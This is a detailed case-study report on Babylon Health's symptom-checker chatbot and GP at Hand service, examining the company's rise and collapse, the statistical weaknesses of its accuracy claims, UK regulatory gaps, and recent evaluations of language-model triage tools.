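# Babylon Health as a case study in AI hype, validation and accountability

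## What Babylon Health was and why it is cited

Babylon Health was a London company that sold video appointments with doctors and a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms. Ali Parsa, a former Goldman Sachs investor who had also set up a private hospital company, founded it in 2013. In 2021 a merger that listed it on the stock market valued it at $4.2 billion. By September 2023 its American business was in liquidation, its British holding company was insolvent, and a US firm had bought most of the British operations for about £500,000.

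People who write about AI in medicine often cite Babylon, partly because of the size of its collapse. A better reason is that doctors had doubted its chatbot since 2017, years before the company ran out of money, while the National Health Service (NHS), Britain's tax-funded health system, kept working with Babylon.

### The chatbot and the clinic

Babylon's publicity often ran its two products together, and so do many later accounts.

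The chatbot was a symptom checker, software that asks people about their symptoms and suggests possible causes and next steps. Part of its job was triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where they should get it. No doctor took part in the conversation. Babylon offered the chatbot in its own app and licensed it to others, including the insurer Prudential in Asia. Babylon said people had used it more than 1.7 million times, according to *Medical Advice From a Bot* in the science magazine Undark.

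GP at Hand was a general practice staffed by human general practitioners (GPs, Britain's family doctors), who saw patients mainly by video. Babylon set it up in 2017 with an existing practice in Hammersmith, west London, according to Pulse's *Former Babylon NHS arm changes its name to eMed GP at Hand*. In August 2021 it became the first practice in England with more than 100,000 patients on one list, Pulse reports. Patients paid nothing for the service. Taylor explains in *Weighed in the Balances* that patients had to register with a practice in Fulham, and that Babylon received the capitation fee, the payment the NHS makes for each registered patient. Babylon received this fee whether or not the patient used the chatbot.

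One app could lead a user to both the GP service and the chatbot, which made them easy to confuse. NHS For Sale's *Babylon Health*, a profile on a website about private companies in the health service, describes GP at Hand as an app that included a chatbot. Sifted's *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (2023) recounts that Matt Hancock, then health secretary, called the GP service "revolutionary" in 2018. Such praise, like a patient's approval of the video doctor, is not evidence that the chatbot can tell indigestion from a heart attack.

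### How the 2018 chatbot worked

Babylon's chatbot worked differently from the large language models that the word "chatbot" now suggests. Hugh Harvey, who worked on regulatory affairs for the company's clinical AI in 2016 and 2017, told Sifted that when he joined, the chatbot ran on an Excel spreadsheet of clinical pathways written by junior doctors. The version Babylon promoted in 2018 used a probabilistic model instead. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), a paper by company staff and outside doctors, outlines the design and notes that Babylon had not yet released the model as of June 2018.

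The core was a graph, a set of points connected by arrows. Each point represented a disease, a symptom or a risk factor such as smoking, and each arrow represented how one of these made another more or less likely. Medical experts decided which points to connect.

The model needed a prior probability for each disease, meaning how common it is before any symptoms are considered. Babylon took these from epidemiological data where it could find them. The model also needed conditional probabilities, such as how often people with a given disease have a given symptom, and for these Babylon asked several doctors for independent estimates. Harvey criticises this reliance on doctors' estimates, so he and Babylon agree that it happened but disagree about its value. Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, told Undark that the design let staff inspect and follow the software's reasoning, which is hard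 to do with a system that learns its own patterns from data. Babylon used deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, in a supporting role, to interpret what users typed and to speed up the calculations.

When a user entered symptoms, the software estimated the probability of each possible disease from how common it was and how well it would explain the symptoms. Johri gave the example of a patient with vomiting, fever and diarrhoea, who is less likely to have malaria in London than in Rwanda, where the disease is more common. The software then asked the follow-up question that would do most to confirm or rule out the disease under consideration.

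At the end it showed a list of possible conditions, called a differential diagnosis. The list included a condition if its probability and severity together passed a threshold. Lowering the threshold improves recall, the share of cases in which the correct condition appears in the list, but reduces precision, the share of listed conditions that are correct. Razzaki and colleagues could shift the balance by changing the settings. The model did not cover skin conditions, pregnancy or childhood illness.

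The software then triaged the patient by choosing among six outcomes: call an ambulance, go to an emergency department, see a GP within six hours, see a GP within a week, visit a pharmacy, or look after yourself. It calculated the expected harm of each outcome from the probability of every disease and the harm the patient would suffer if they had that disease and followed that advice. It added a penalty for sending people to more urgent care than they needed, then recommended the outcome with the lowest total.

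As an invented example, suppose the model gives a patient a 4% chance of a heart attack and a 96% chance of indigestion. "Visit a pharmacy" has a harm score of 100 if the cause is a heart attack and 0 if it is indigestion. "Call an ambulance" scores 5 for a heart attack and 2 for indigestion, because the ambulance would be wasted. The expected harm is 0.04 × 100 = 4 for the pharmacy and 0.04 × 5 + 0.96 × 2 = 2.12 for the ambulance, so the software recommends an ambulance even though indigestion is far more likely. If the chance of a heart attack is 1% instead, the expected harm is 1 for the pharmacy and 2.03 for the ambulance, so the software recommends the pharmacy. A difference of a few percentage points can therefore change the advice, and these probabilities rest partly on doctors' estimates. If the patient is in fact having a heart attack, the pharmacy recommendation is under-triage,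 meaning advice less urgent than the condition requires.

Alongside this sum, Babylon used fixed rules for "red-flag" symptoms, so that certain combinations led to a set triage outcome whatever the cause. The system's safety therefore depended on the graph, the estimates, the harm scores and the rules, and on whether the software correctly interpreted what the user typed.

### From founding to sale

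Most of the early dates below come from Babylon's annual report for 2022, republished as InsuranceNewsNet's *BABYLON HOLDINGS LTD* (2023).

- 2013: Parsa founds the company.
- 2014: Babylon registers with the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health care providers in England, and contracts with the NHS.
- 2016: It launches in Rwanda, its first market abroad.
- 2017: GP at Hand opens.
- 27 June 2018: At the Royal College of Physicians in London, Babylon claims that its AI can diagnose common diseases as well as doctors, on the strength of its own study and a score on exam questions.
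- August 2019: It announces a $550 million funding round.
- 2020: It enters the US market.
- 21 October 2021: It merges with Alkuri Global, a listed shell company, and its shares start trading in New York the next day, according to Wilson Sonsini (2021), its lawyers.
- August to October 2022: It ends two NHS hospital partnerships and closes GP at Hand's Birmingham service.
- 29 June 2023: The New York exchange suspends the shares, as NYSE (2023) announced.
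- 7 August 2023: Babylon discloses that a rescue deal has failed and that it is leaving its core US business.
- 9 August 2023: Babylon Inc., a US subsidiary, files for bankruptcy.
- 30 August 2023: Administrators take over Babylon Group Holdings in London. Within days they announce a sale to eMed, an American company that sells home testing kits.

Several of these entries are disputed. Some accounts put the 2019 round at about $380 million, others at $550 million. Babylon's company filing *Agreements with Shareholders* explains the lower figure. On 1 August 2019, Babylon sold $320.3 million of new shares and converted $57.1 million of earlier loans into shares, issuing about $377 million of shares in all. The higher figure, which Babylon announced, included money it had not received. Billing (2020), in *The missing piece of Babylon Health's $550m round*, got the breakdown from the head of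 VNV Global, a Swedish investor in the company: $400 million committed in 2019, an option for one investor to add $50 million, and a last $100 million that came only in late 2020, as a convertible loan.

The $4.2 billion figure was the merging parties' own valuation of the combined company in June 2021, and it included an estimated $575 million of proceeds, according to Freshfields (2021), the law firm that advised Parsa. Investors then pulled out on the eve of the listing, leaving a $300 million shortfall, Sifted reports. By June 2022, Babylon's market value was about $334 million.

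Dates for the bankruptcy vary because several companies failed, under two legal systems. Babylon's *Form 8-K* (2023), the disclosure of 7 August, only warned that bankruptcy might follow. Two days later, Babylon Inc. filed for liquidation in a Delaware court under Chapter 7 of the US bankruptcy code. A second US subsidiary also filed. In Britain, The Gazette's *Appointment of Administrators* (2023), the official notice, gives 30 August as the date for the holding company. Babylon Partners, the division that held the symptom checker, also went into administration, according to Sifted.

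NHS For Sale says on the same page both that GP at Hand was part of the sale and that it was not. The administrators told Pulse that it could not have been, because the practice belonged to a separate partnership that had a contract with Babylon. eMed bought the clinical business that supplied the practice with doctors and technology, and GP at Hand's *Our Partnerships* lists "Babylon Healthcare Services Ltd (t/a eMed)" as a subcontractor. The confusion probably arose because the practice took the name eMed GP at Hand.

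The sale brought in about £500,000, while Babylon owed its main lender, AlbaCore Capital, $380.5 million, according to HLTH's *Bankrupt digital health company Babylon sells U.K. assets for just $620,000* (2023). The chatbot's accuracy can explain little of that debt. By 2022 Babylon drew 92.5% of its revenue from contracts, mostly with US health plans, under which it received a fixed sum per member and covered the members' medical costs. Licensing software supplied 2.6%, down from 31% two years earlier. The contracts brought in $1,026 million in 2022, and the company's medical claims came to $1,017 million, not counting the cost of its own doctors, software or offices. Babylon lost $221 million that year.

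GP at Hand had the same problem on a smaller scale. A former employee told Sifted that the NHS paid roughly £100 a year per patient, and according to Taylor, each patient asked for about six consultations a year. Taylor concludes that the app failed at its purpose, which was to let Babylon provide primary care more cheaply than ordinary GPs. He also writes that nobody yet knows whether the app is safe. The bankruptcy does not settle that question, because a company can succeed or fail regardless of how good its symptom checker is.

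### Four lessons people draw

Critics use the case to argue that medical AI needs independent testing and proper government regulation, that buyers and patients should distrust claims made to please investors, and that institutions should protect people who raise concerns.

Margaret McCartney, a GP in Glasgow who argues for independent testing, told Undark that the NHS had commissioned Babylon without tests on real patients and "without any independent scrutiny". She found it "staggering" that regulators seemed content. Babylon replied that it had met the NHS's requirements and the rules of every country it worked in, and that trials were forthcoming.

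Taylor recalls that Babylon declined to give regulators evidence that its algorithm was safe and accurate, arguing that the app offered information and not advice. He calls this "legalistic hair-splitting". The distinction matters because how strictly a device is regulated depends largely on its intended purpose, which is what its maker says it is for. Babylon's own scientists were careful about the distinction. Razzaki and colleagues used the word "diagnosis" in their paper's title but said in a footnote that the chatbot does not provide one.

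Harvey told Sifted that Babylon won its funding and contracts by promising that its AI would work, and that the AI never did. But he left the company in 2017, so he did not see the later versions from the inside.

People who argue for protecting critics usually cite David Watkins, a cancer doctor who began reporting the chatbot's errors to regulators in 2017 and did so for years under a pseudonym. Telecare Aware's *Echoes of Theranos in Babylon Health?* presents him as the first person to see through the company. It treats his story more as a vindication than as a proposal for new protections, but others have readily drawn that proposal from it because Babylon also used legal action against its critics.

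Each lesson sounds sensible and might be right even if Babylon were a poor example of it. The next sections examine how well the case supports these lessons, looking in turn at tests on vignettes (written descriptions of invented patients), regulators' records and data from the live service, and the testimony of critics and former staff.

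## Tests of the chatbot on written patient cases

Babylon based its public claims about accuracy on vignettes, which are written patient cases. Vignettes are useful because the writer fixes the right answer in advance and can include rare diseases that would otherwise require a very large trial with real patients. But the score depends heavily on who writes the cases, who types them in and who marks the answers, and people connected with Babylon often did these jobs.

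### The first tests, 2016 and 2017

*Sorting out symptoms* (Middleton, Butt and colleagues, 2016) tested an older version of the chatbot, which gave triage advice but no list of possible conditions. The whole team, including Parsa, worked at Babylon. A company medical expert who had not helped to build the software wrote 102 vignettes. Professional actors learned them, consulted doctors and nurses in character, and then used the app. Three clinicians voted on how urgent each case was.

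The app agreed with them in 88.2% of cases, and the nurses did in 73.5%. For the doctors, the paper gives 75.5% in the text and 77.5% in the table. The other figures in the table imply that the doctors got 79 of 102 cases right, so 77.5% is probably correct.

The paper claims that the app's advice was safe in 100% of cases. The app gave two patients less urgent advice than the clinicians had chosen, but Middleton and colleagues considered that advice medically reasonable. The app also sent every emergency to hospital, but the table implies only 17 emergencies. A system that misses one emergency in ten would still have about a one-in-six chance of catching all 17. The systematic review *Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems* (2022) classes the paper as a commentary without peer review and with a conflict of interest. The review gives the app's accuracy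 as 90%, its score when a medical expert rather than an actor operated it.

Babylon's symptom checker did much worse in an outside test in 2017, when the magazine WIRED UK compared several checkers with help from Hamish Fraser and David Wong, two health informatics researchers. According to Undark, Babylon's came last at identifying common illnesses, including asthma and shingles. Fraser later told Undark that he had known nothing about the companies before the test and had expected Babylon to disappear after it. The two results are compatible because Middleton and colleagues scored urgency, while WIRED UK scored the illness named. Undark gives only the ranking, so it is hard to know how far behind Babylon was. The company replaced the software a year later.

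### The 2018 study

Razzaki and colleagues tested the replacement, the probabilistic model, in June 2018. Outside doctors helped write 100 vignettes, each about one condition that the software covered. GPs, some of them Babylon employees, played the patients. Seven other GPs, hired for the test, played the doctors. The "patients" volunteered some facts and gave others only when asked directly, so the test covered skill in asking questions as well as the final answer.

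The chatbot handled all 100 cases, while each doctor saw between 47 and 78. The doctors had to pick their diagnoses from the software's list of conditions so that a judge could not tell their answers from the chatbot's. Razzaki and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped the doctors, since the right answer was always on the list, but may also have kept them from giving fuller answers.

| Measure | Babylon | Average of seven doctors | Range among doctors | Average without Doctor B |
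|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80.0% | 83.9% | 64.1–93.8% | 87.2% |
| Precision | 44.4% | 43.6% | 33.9–56.5% | 44.7% |
| Triage safety | 97.0% | 93.1% | 88.2–100% | 93.7% |
| Triage appropriateness | 90.0% | 90.5% | 85.7–94.1% | 90.6% |

"Safe" here means at least as urgent as the judge's minimum, and "appropriate" means neither too cautious nor too relaxed. The last column is calculated from the published figures and does not appear in the paper. Doctor B had by far the lowest recall and saw the most cases. Without Doctor B, the doctors' average recall rises to about 87%, and Babylon's recall of 80.0% is lower than every remaining doctor's.

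The study was also too small to show whether the chatbot was as good as the average doctor or clearly worse, since either kind of chatbot could easily have scored 80 out of 100. That score gives a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) of about 71% to 87%, by another calculation that is not in the paper.

Three doctors also rated the lists of possible conditions without knowing who had produced them. An outside judge, Benjamin White of Harvard, found 83.0% of Babylon's lists acceptable, against 78.2–97.9% of the individual doctors' lists. One of Babylon's own GPs accepted 52.0% of the chatbot's lists, against 76.9–93.8% for the doctors. Another accepted 53.0%, against 51.3–82.4%. Razzaki and colleagues called Babylon's lists comparable to the doctors' in the ratings by White and the second GP, because those scores fell within the doctors' range. But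 all three raters gave Doctor B the lowest score of any doctor, and all three scored Babylon below every other doctor.

Razzaki and colleagues suspected that the two GPs disliked long lists. When the chatbot's settings were changed to produce shorter ones, the GPs' ratings rose markedly, which supports this explanation. But shorter lists also lower recall, so the better ratings and the 80.0% recall were not achieved by the same version of the chatbot.

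Triage safety was Babylon's best result. White set the acceptable range of urgency for each case, and three Babylon GPs then did the same. The chatbot beat the doctors' average on safety under all four standards, but its results varied widely with the standard used. By White's standard, 3% of its advice was unsafe. By one GP's standard, 19% of the same advice was unsafe, as was about a quarter of the human doctors' advice. White was not fully independent of the test, because he had helped to write the vignettes, according to the paper's acknowledgements. The chatbot's safety score of 97 out of 100 under his standard also has a margin of error, from about 92% to 99%, which includes the doctors' 93.1%.

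### The 81% exam score

Babylon's publicity relied on the company's claim that its AI had scored 81% on a representative sample of questions from the MRCGP, the exam that doctors in Britain take to become GPs (Digital Health, *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’*, 2018).

The 81% figure is not in the paper. Razzaki and colleagues report scores of 13 out of 15 (86.7%) on cases modelled on the written exam and 27 out of 36 (75.0%) on cases modelled on the clinical exam. The 81% is probably the plain average of these two percentages, 80.8%, which gives the 15 written-exam cases as much weight as the 36 clinical-exam cases. Pooling the cases gives 40 out of 51, or 78%. The cases came from a self-test website and two revision books.

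The scoring was also generous, because an answer counted as correct if the right condition appeared anywhere in the chatbot's top three. The choice of rule changed who scored higher in another part of the study, where the chatbot and three doctors worked through 30 vignettes from a 2015 BMJ audit of symptom checkers. The doctors led by 75.3% to 70.0% when only the first condition named counted, but the chatbot led by 96.7% to 90.3% when the top three did.

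Razzaki and colleagues compared the software's exam results with 72%, the average pass mark over five years. A pass mark is the least a candidate needs, so it is a poor stand-in for what doctors typically score. It also applied to the whole exam, which covers much more than diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge this and say they did not show that the software could pass the full exam. With only 51 cases, the software's true rate could have been anywhere from about 65% to 88%, so the claim that it beat 72% is also uncertain.

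Undark reports that three medical bodies publicly questioned Babylon's claims: the British Medical Association, the Royal College of General Practitioners, and the Royal College of Physicians, which had provided the venue for the presentation and helped with the study.

### The critics and Babylon's replies

Two days after the presentation, Enrico Coiera, who directs a health informatics centre at Macquarie University in Sydney, posted a critique, *Paper Review* (Coiera, 2018). He praised Babylon for publishing at all but criticised the study's design in detail. That November, he and the two researchers from the WIRED UK test wrote a letter to The Lancet, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (Fraser, Coiera and Wong, 2018). Johri, Babylon's chief scientist, sent Digital Health a long reply.

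The most serious objection is that doctors, not patients, entered the data into the chatbot. Coiera pointed out that a person who turns a vignette into terms the software recognises may do some of the clinical thinking without noticing, and that GPs employed by Babylon might know how to phrase information for the chatbot. Razzaki and colleagues had chosen GPs over actors so that the "patients" would interpret the vignettes accurately. Johri answered that the study was a controlled pilot and that the paper had called for larger real-world studies. This concedes the point. The study left out the hard case for a symptom checker, a frightened person describing chest pain in their own words.

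Coiera also objected that Babylon was tested only on conditions it covered, while the doctors were not allowed to skip cases they were bad at. Johri replied that the 2015 BMJ audit had likewise given each symptom checker only relevant vignettes. That is a fair defence when comparing symptom checkers with each other, but a weaker one when comparing them with GPs, who have to deal with any condition a patient brings.

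Coiera went too far when he likened the study to testing software on the data used to develop it. Razzaki and colleagues state that they kept the test vignettes completely separate from those that informed the model, and a model can cover a disease without having seen the test case. Coiera also calculated that each doctor should have seen at most 16 cases, apparently overlooking that the "patients" took on new vignettes within each round. His broader complaint holds up because the doctors and the chatbot saw different sets of cases, and the paper does not explain how Babylon allocated them.

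Coiera calculated that without Doctor B, the humans did better than the chatbot on every diagnostic measure, and the published figures support his calculation. Johri replied that all the doctors were registered and regularly saw real patients, and that even without Doctor B the chatbot performed much like Doctors A and D. Both statements are true, but Doctor A had the lowest recall of the remaining six, so the comparison with A and D is weak support for a claim that the chatbot matches doctors in general. Johri answered the complaint that nobody had tested whether the differences were due to chance by saying that the aim had been an initial comparison, not a detailed statistical analysis.

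Fraser and colleagues concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that Babylon could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that it "might perform significantly worse". They allowed that the system might be better than the average symptom checker. Johri protested that Babylon had never meant to claim superiority in natural settings. By then the two sides nearly agreed on what the study could prove, but they still disagreed sharply about whether it justified publicly announcing that the AI was "on-par with human doctors". The critics had the better case on that point. Megan Mahoney, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the paper, told Undark it was "great for an internal validation study" but that she would never bring the software into a medical practice on that basis alone.

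### The peer-reviewed version and the promised trials

The study passed peer review two years later as *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020), which reported the same June 2018 role-play and the same scores. The paper left out the exam section, which had been the basis for the 81%. Its summary called the chatbot's safety "comparable" to that of doctors, whereas the 2018 summary had called its triage safer on average. The stronger wording still appeared later in the paper. The new version also described the model more fully, published the vignettes and cited the Lancet letter.

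Baker and colleagues added confidence intervals for the doctors' averages but not for Babylon's results. The interval for the doctors' recall ran from 75.6% to 92.3%, which confirms that a sample of seven doctors can establish little. The average still included Doctor B, and GPs still played the patients.

Babylon promised better evidence in November 2018, when Johri said that the company and its academic partners were already carrying out a larger real-world study and would submit it for peer review. He later told Undark that Babylon would submit a trial protocol to a journal within several months and run trials in Britain. Baker and colleagues report no results from the larger study or the British trials. They mention trials under way in Rwanda and again call for studies in real clinics, first observational and then randomised. At the end of 2020, Babylon's main published comparison with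 doctors was still the study it had described as a pilot.

### The same argument in 2026

Two evaluations in 2026 have revived the dispute over vignettes. Both tested systems that use large language models and are far more capable than Babylon's hand-built network. They are relevant to how such tests should be designed, but their scores don't indicate how good Babylon's chatbot was.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it independently in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 vignettes and ran each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. The service under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of an immediate trip to hospital.

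Those 64 responses came from only four vignettes, which covered a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the service made no such errors in 128 responses. The 52% error rate is therefore good evidence of a weakness in particular cases, but it does not reliably indicate how often the service misses emergencies overall.

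Coiera has objected to this test too, although this one made the software look bad. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), he, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the four emergency vignettes to six other language models. With the original instructions, which required a single letter from A to D and forbade questions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they asked for a letter in reply to the same rewritten cases.

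Every free-text answer marked as a failure was advice to see a doctor the same day, often with instructions to go to hospital if a symptom or test result got worse. The scoring system had no category for that. A doctor who reviewed a sample also disagreed with the official answer for asthma, much as Babylon's judges had disagreed with one another. In their reply, Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and because each format produced new answers, they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in the scoring. They want tests in which the model can ask questions, as the chatbot could in Babylon's flawed 2018 study, and receive scripted answers.

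Microsoft's case is closer to Babylon's because the company itself compared its system with doctors. The system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of experts that decides step by step what to ask and which tests to order. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced that it had solved up to 85% of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the doctors' rate. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the 21 doctors had to work without textbooks or colleagues.

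The version published in Science in October 2026 partly addressed that objection. According to Park's (박, 2026) report for the Korean news site iNews24, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, MAI-DxO scored 83% on 304 cases, against 22% for doctors without reference material and 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and search the internet. Access to references therefore made a difference, but doctors who had it still scored 47 points below MAI-DxO. Changing which doctors were included could not erase a gap that large, whereas Babylon's parity with doctors disappeared when Doctor B was dropped.

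Park relays TechCrunch's objection that the comparison pitted Microsoft's system against general physicians, whereas hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the cases were simulations, which did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft has partnered with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study the system with real patients.

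## Regulators' records and data from the live service

No regulator had to see any test results before Babylon released its chatbot. British law let the company decide what its software was for, place it in the lowest risk class and offer it to the public without an outside check.

### How the chatbot reached the public

The chatbot's risk class depended largely on the intended purpose Babylon stated for it. Under Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software meant to allow "direct diagnosis" generally belonged in Class IIa, where an outside body must assess a product before it goes on sale. Most other medical software belonged in Class I, the lowest class, and Babylon put its chatbot there.

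The company then declared that the chatbot met the legal requirements and registered it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator. According to *AI in medicine must be rigorously tested*, McCartney's BMJ column of April 2018, the MHRA described registration as purely administrative. Its staff record what kinds of device a company makes, but do not assess, certify or approve them. Babylon had been describing its app as "certified as a medical device with the MHRA", and the agency said it would ask the company to change the wording. Medical Brief, summarising a press report, notes that the chatbot was in the same device class as spectacles and sticking plasters.

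The maker of a Class I device still had to hold evidence that the device was safe, but nobody outside the company had to read that evidence. When McCartney asked for the evidence behind Babylon's symptom checker for children, the company told her it would not respond.

Babylon warned users in the small print that the app "does not constitute medical advice, diagnosis, or treatment". Yet the NHS was piloting a version in north London as "NHS 111 powered by Babylon" (NHS 111 is the health service's telephone advice line). McCartney described the app as the front door into NHS care. Two months after her column, Babylon made its public claim to match doctors.

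This gap mattered because the 2002 regulations define a device's purpose by the maker's promotional material as well as its labels and instructions. A regulator who accepted Babylon's publicity could have argued that the chatbot offered diagnosis and belonged in Class IIa. Babylon had a possible answer, since its boldest claim was about a model it had not yet released. The MHRA seems never to have pressed Babylon on the classification. Watkins, the cancer doctor who reported the chatbot's errors, said on television in 2020 that the agency had never regulated the chatbot as a diagnostic tool. LSE's *Future of NHS health research*, an academic commentary, makes the same claim.

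### The inspectors and the advertising ruling

The CQC's dispute with Babylon was about the company's doctors. In July 2017 the CQC inspected Babylon's private service, which sold ten-minute video calls with GPs. The CQC's concerns included the possible misuse of prescriptions, according to Digital Health's *Babylon Healthcare drops legal challenge against CQC* (2017). That December, Babylon went to the High Court to stop the CQC from publishing its findings.

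Babylon accused the CQC of bias. According to Digital Health's *Babylon threatened to sue CQC, emails reveal* (2018), it complained that Steve Field, the chief inspector of primary care, had roles at two organisations that were planning their own digital services. It also claimed that the inspectors were not qualified to judge a digital provider. The court refused an injunction, and the CQC published its report on 8 December with minor amendments. Babylon then dropped the case and paid £11,000 towards the CQC's costs, so its bias claims never went to a full hearing. The CQC had criticised other online services too, and in June 2017 it found a competitor, Push Doctor, neither safe nor effective, according to pharmaphorum's *Online doctor service Babylon tried to gag critical report*.

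Babylon's later inspections went better. CQC's *Babylon Healthcare Services Ltd* (2019) records an overall rating of "good" for the private service in December 2019. Inspectors found comprehensive systems for managing risk but still wanted the company to fix inconsistent record-keeping, according to Digital Health (2019). Postelnicu's *Third-party evaluation of Babylon GP at Hand* reports that GP at Hand, the NHS practice, had also been rated "good" overall earlier that year, though inspectors told it to improve its effectiveness. Anyone who cites the 2017 report should also cite these ratings. Neither the 2017 criticism nor the later praise is good evidence about the chatbot. McCartney noted that the 2017 report did not mention whether the app was reliable, even though Babylon used it to direct people to or away from its doctors.

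The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) also ruled against Babylon in October 2018, over adverts for GP at Hand. ASA's *Babylon Healthcare Services Ltd* lists three complaints: that the adverts did not tell patients they would have to leave their current GP, that they did not explain the limited catchment area, and that "See an NHS GP in minutes" was misleading when registration could take three weeks. *GP at Hand adverts were misleading to patients, watchdog rules* (Rimmer, 2018) reports that the ASA barred adverts that hid the need to leave one's GP. The complaints did not concern the chatbot's accuracy or the "100% safe" claim from Babylon's 2016 study, although people sometimes mistake the ruling for one on safety.

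### The MHRA's letter

*Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (Lintern, The Independent, 2021) reports that the MHRA began looking at safety concerns about the chatbot in 2018. According to Medical Brief, Babylon said at the time that it had answered the agency's questions and that the agency had confirmed there was no formal investigation. Watkins received a reply from the MHRA in August 2019 but told Pulse he thought the agency was not doing enough to protect patients. He met MHRA officials in October 2020, and they wrote to him in December.

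Carding (2021), of the Health Service Journal, first reported the letter on 4 March 2021, and Lintern quoted from it two days later. Duncan McPherson, the MHRA's clinical director for devices, had told Watkins, "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share." TechCrunch also covered the letter, and MedCity News checked the text (*Babylon continues buying spree with another California-based practice*, 2021), so there is little doubt that it is genuine.

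It is harder to say how much the sentence proves, because McPherson was endorsing all of Watkins's concerns together. According to MedCity News, Watkins had used the meeting to raise the chatbot's safety, Babylon's promotional claims about its AI, and a data breach in which an app user could open recordings of other patients' video consultations. McPherson did not publish a test of the chatbot, an error rate or a finding that it had harmed anyone. But a senior official at the responsible agency had heard the criticisms in detail and agreed with them, which makes it hard to dismiss Watkins as a lone crank. McPherson also wrote that several of the issues fell outside the MHRA's existing remit and might shape future rules.

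Babylon told Lintern that it did not believe the MHRA had made any public statement about the product's safety or compliance, "nor has it imposed any regulatory penalties". The company said it met the highest standards and had passed several independent assessments in three years. It told MedCity News that it had never received notice of regulatory action.

The lack of a public statement is weak evidence in Babylon's favour, because McPherson had explained in the same letter that confidentiality prevented the agency from saying more about any specific investigation. The lack of a penalty is stronger evidence, and suggests that Babylon broke no rule the MHRA was ready to enforce, though those rules had required little of the company.

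### The refusal to release correspondence

On 10 March 2021, within a week of the first news story, someone asked the MHRA for its correspondence with doctors about Babylon since March 2019. The agency refused, and its *Freedom of Information request about Babylon Health correspondence (FOI 21/248)* (2021) gives the legal reasons. Section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts information that another law forbids an authority to release. Here that law was section 237 of the Enterprise Act 2002, which protects what an authority learns about a business in the course of its work. This protection lasts only as long as the business does, and the MHRA said that Babylon was "a business which continues to exist".

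Babylon's collapse therefore weakens the grounds for the refusal. NHS For Sale now lists Babylon as no longer an operating company. The refusal may still hold, because a company that has stopped trading exists in law until it is formally dissolved, and Babylon consisted of several companies. The MHRA could also cite other exemptions, such as those for personal or confidential information. A new request would have to name the right company and establish whether it still exists.

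### What the NHS learned from the live service

The NHS assessed the chatbot once, in November 2018, when NHS England reviewed the safety cases for GP at Hand, including the symptom checker, and concluded that each "meets the standards required". A safety case is a developer's documented argument that it has found and controlled the risks in its product. Reviewing one can reveal that a company has overlooked a hazard, but it doesn't measure how often the software is wrong. IE CGC's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health*, a university teaching case, mentions an earlier internal check that found the triage appropriate in every case, and adds that further details do not appear to be public.

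A larger, independent evaluation followed in May 2019. NHS England, which had formally objected to a further expansion of GP at Hand, and the local NHS commissioning body paid £250,000 for it, according to Digital Health's *Funding model for GP at Hand ‘not appropriate’, Ipsos Mori review finds* (2019). The polling company Ipsos MORI carried it out with Chris Salisbury, a professor of primary care at Bristol, and health economists from York. *Private Video Consultation Services and the Future of Primary Care* (Salisbury, Quigley and colleagues, 2020) describes the method and its limits.

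The team surveyed patients online, interviewed 36 current and former patients and 14 staff, and analysed routine NHS data. Only 1,452 of 23,073 patients answered the survey, about 6%. The researchers compared them with London patients of similar age, work status and health who had answered the national GP survey. Among GP at Hand's respondents, 58% rated their overall experience "very good", against 35% of the comparison group. This matching can't correct for the possibility that satisfied patients were more likely to reply.

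About 94% of the patients were under 45, and only 0.28% were over 70, compared with 12% at an average English practice. Two-thirds lived in more affluent areas. Apart from asthma, they had fewer long-term conditions than other people of their age and sex. But they consulted about 4.3 times a year, which is more than the national average for their age, though fewer than the six that Taylor gives.

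Emergency department visits appeared to fall after patients joined GP at Hand. Salisbury and colleagues do not attribute the fall to the service, because other differences between the groups could explain it. GP at Hand's patients also used hospitals less than average both before and after they registered.

None of this shows how accurate the chatbot was. Ipsos MORI had warned in an interim report that it would not assess the symptom checker comprehensively and could offer only qualitative evidence on safety, according to Pulse's *Babylon GP at Hand evaluation will not determine whether service is ‘safe’*. To measure accuracy, researchers would have needed the chatbot's advice in each conversation and a reliable record of what turned out to be wrong with the patient. They would also have had to trace the people who followed advice to stay at home and never spoke to a doctor, since those cases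 could include the most dangerous mistakes. The evaluators had no data on the problems patients came in with, how they fared or where doctors referred them.

Even with better data, the patients' youth would have made the chatbot's faults harder to notice. In an invented example, ten of GP at Hand's patients have a heart attack in a year, and five of them consult the chatbot first. If the chatbot misses one in five, it misses one that year. A practice could easily go a year without noticing a fault that would be deadly in an older population.

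Marcus Zachary, one of Babylon's US executives, told MedCity News in 2021 that up to 30% of the interactions the company saw were with the AI alone. If so, many people took the software's advice without a clinician reviewing it, but the figure doesn't show what happened to them.

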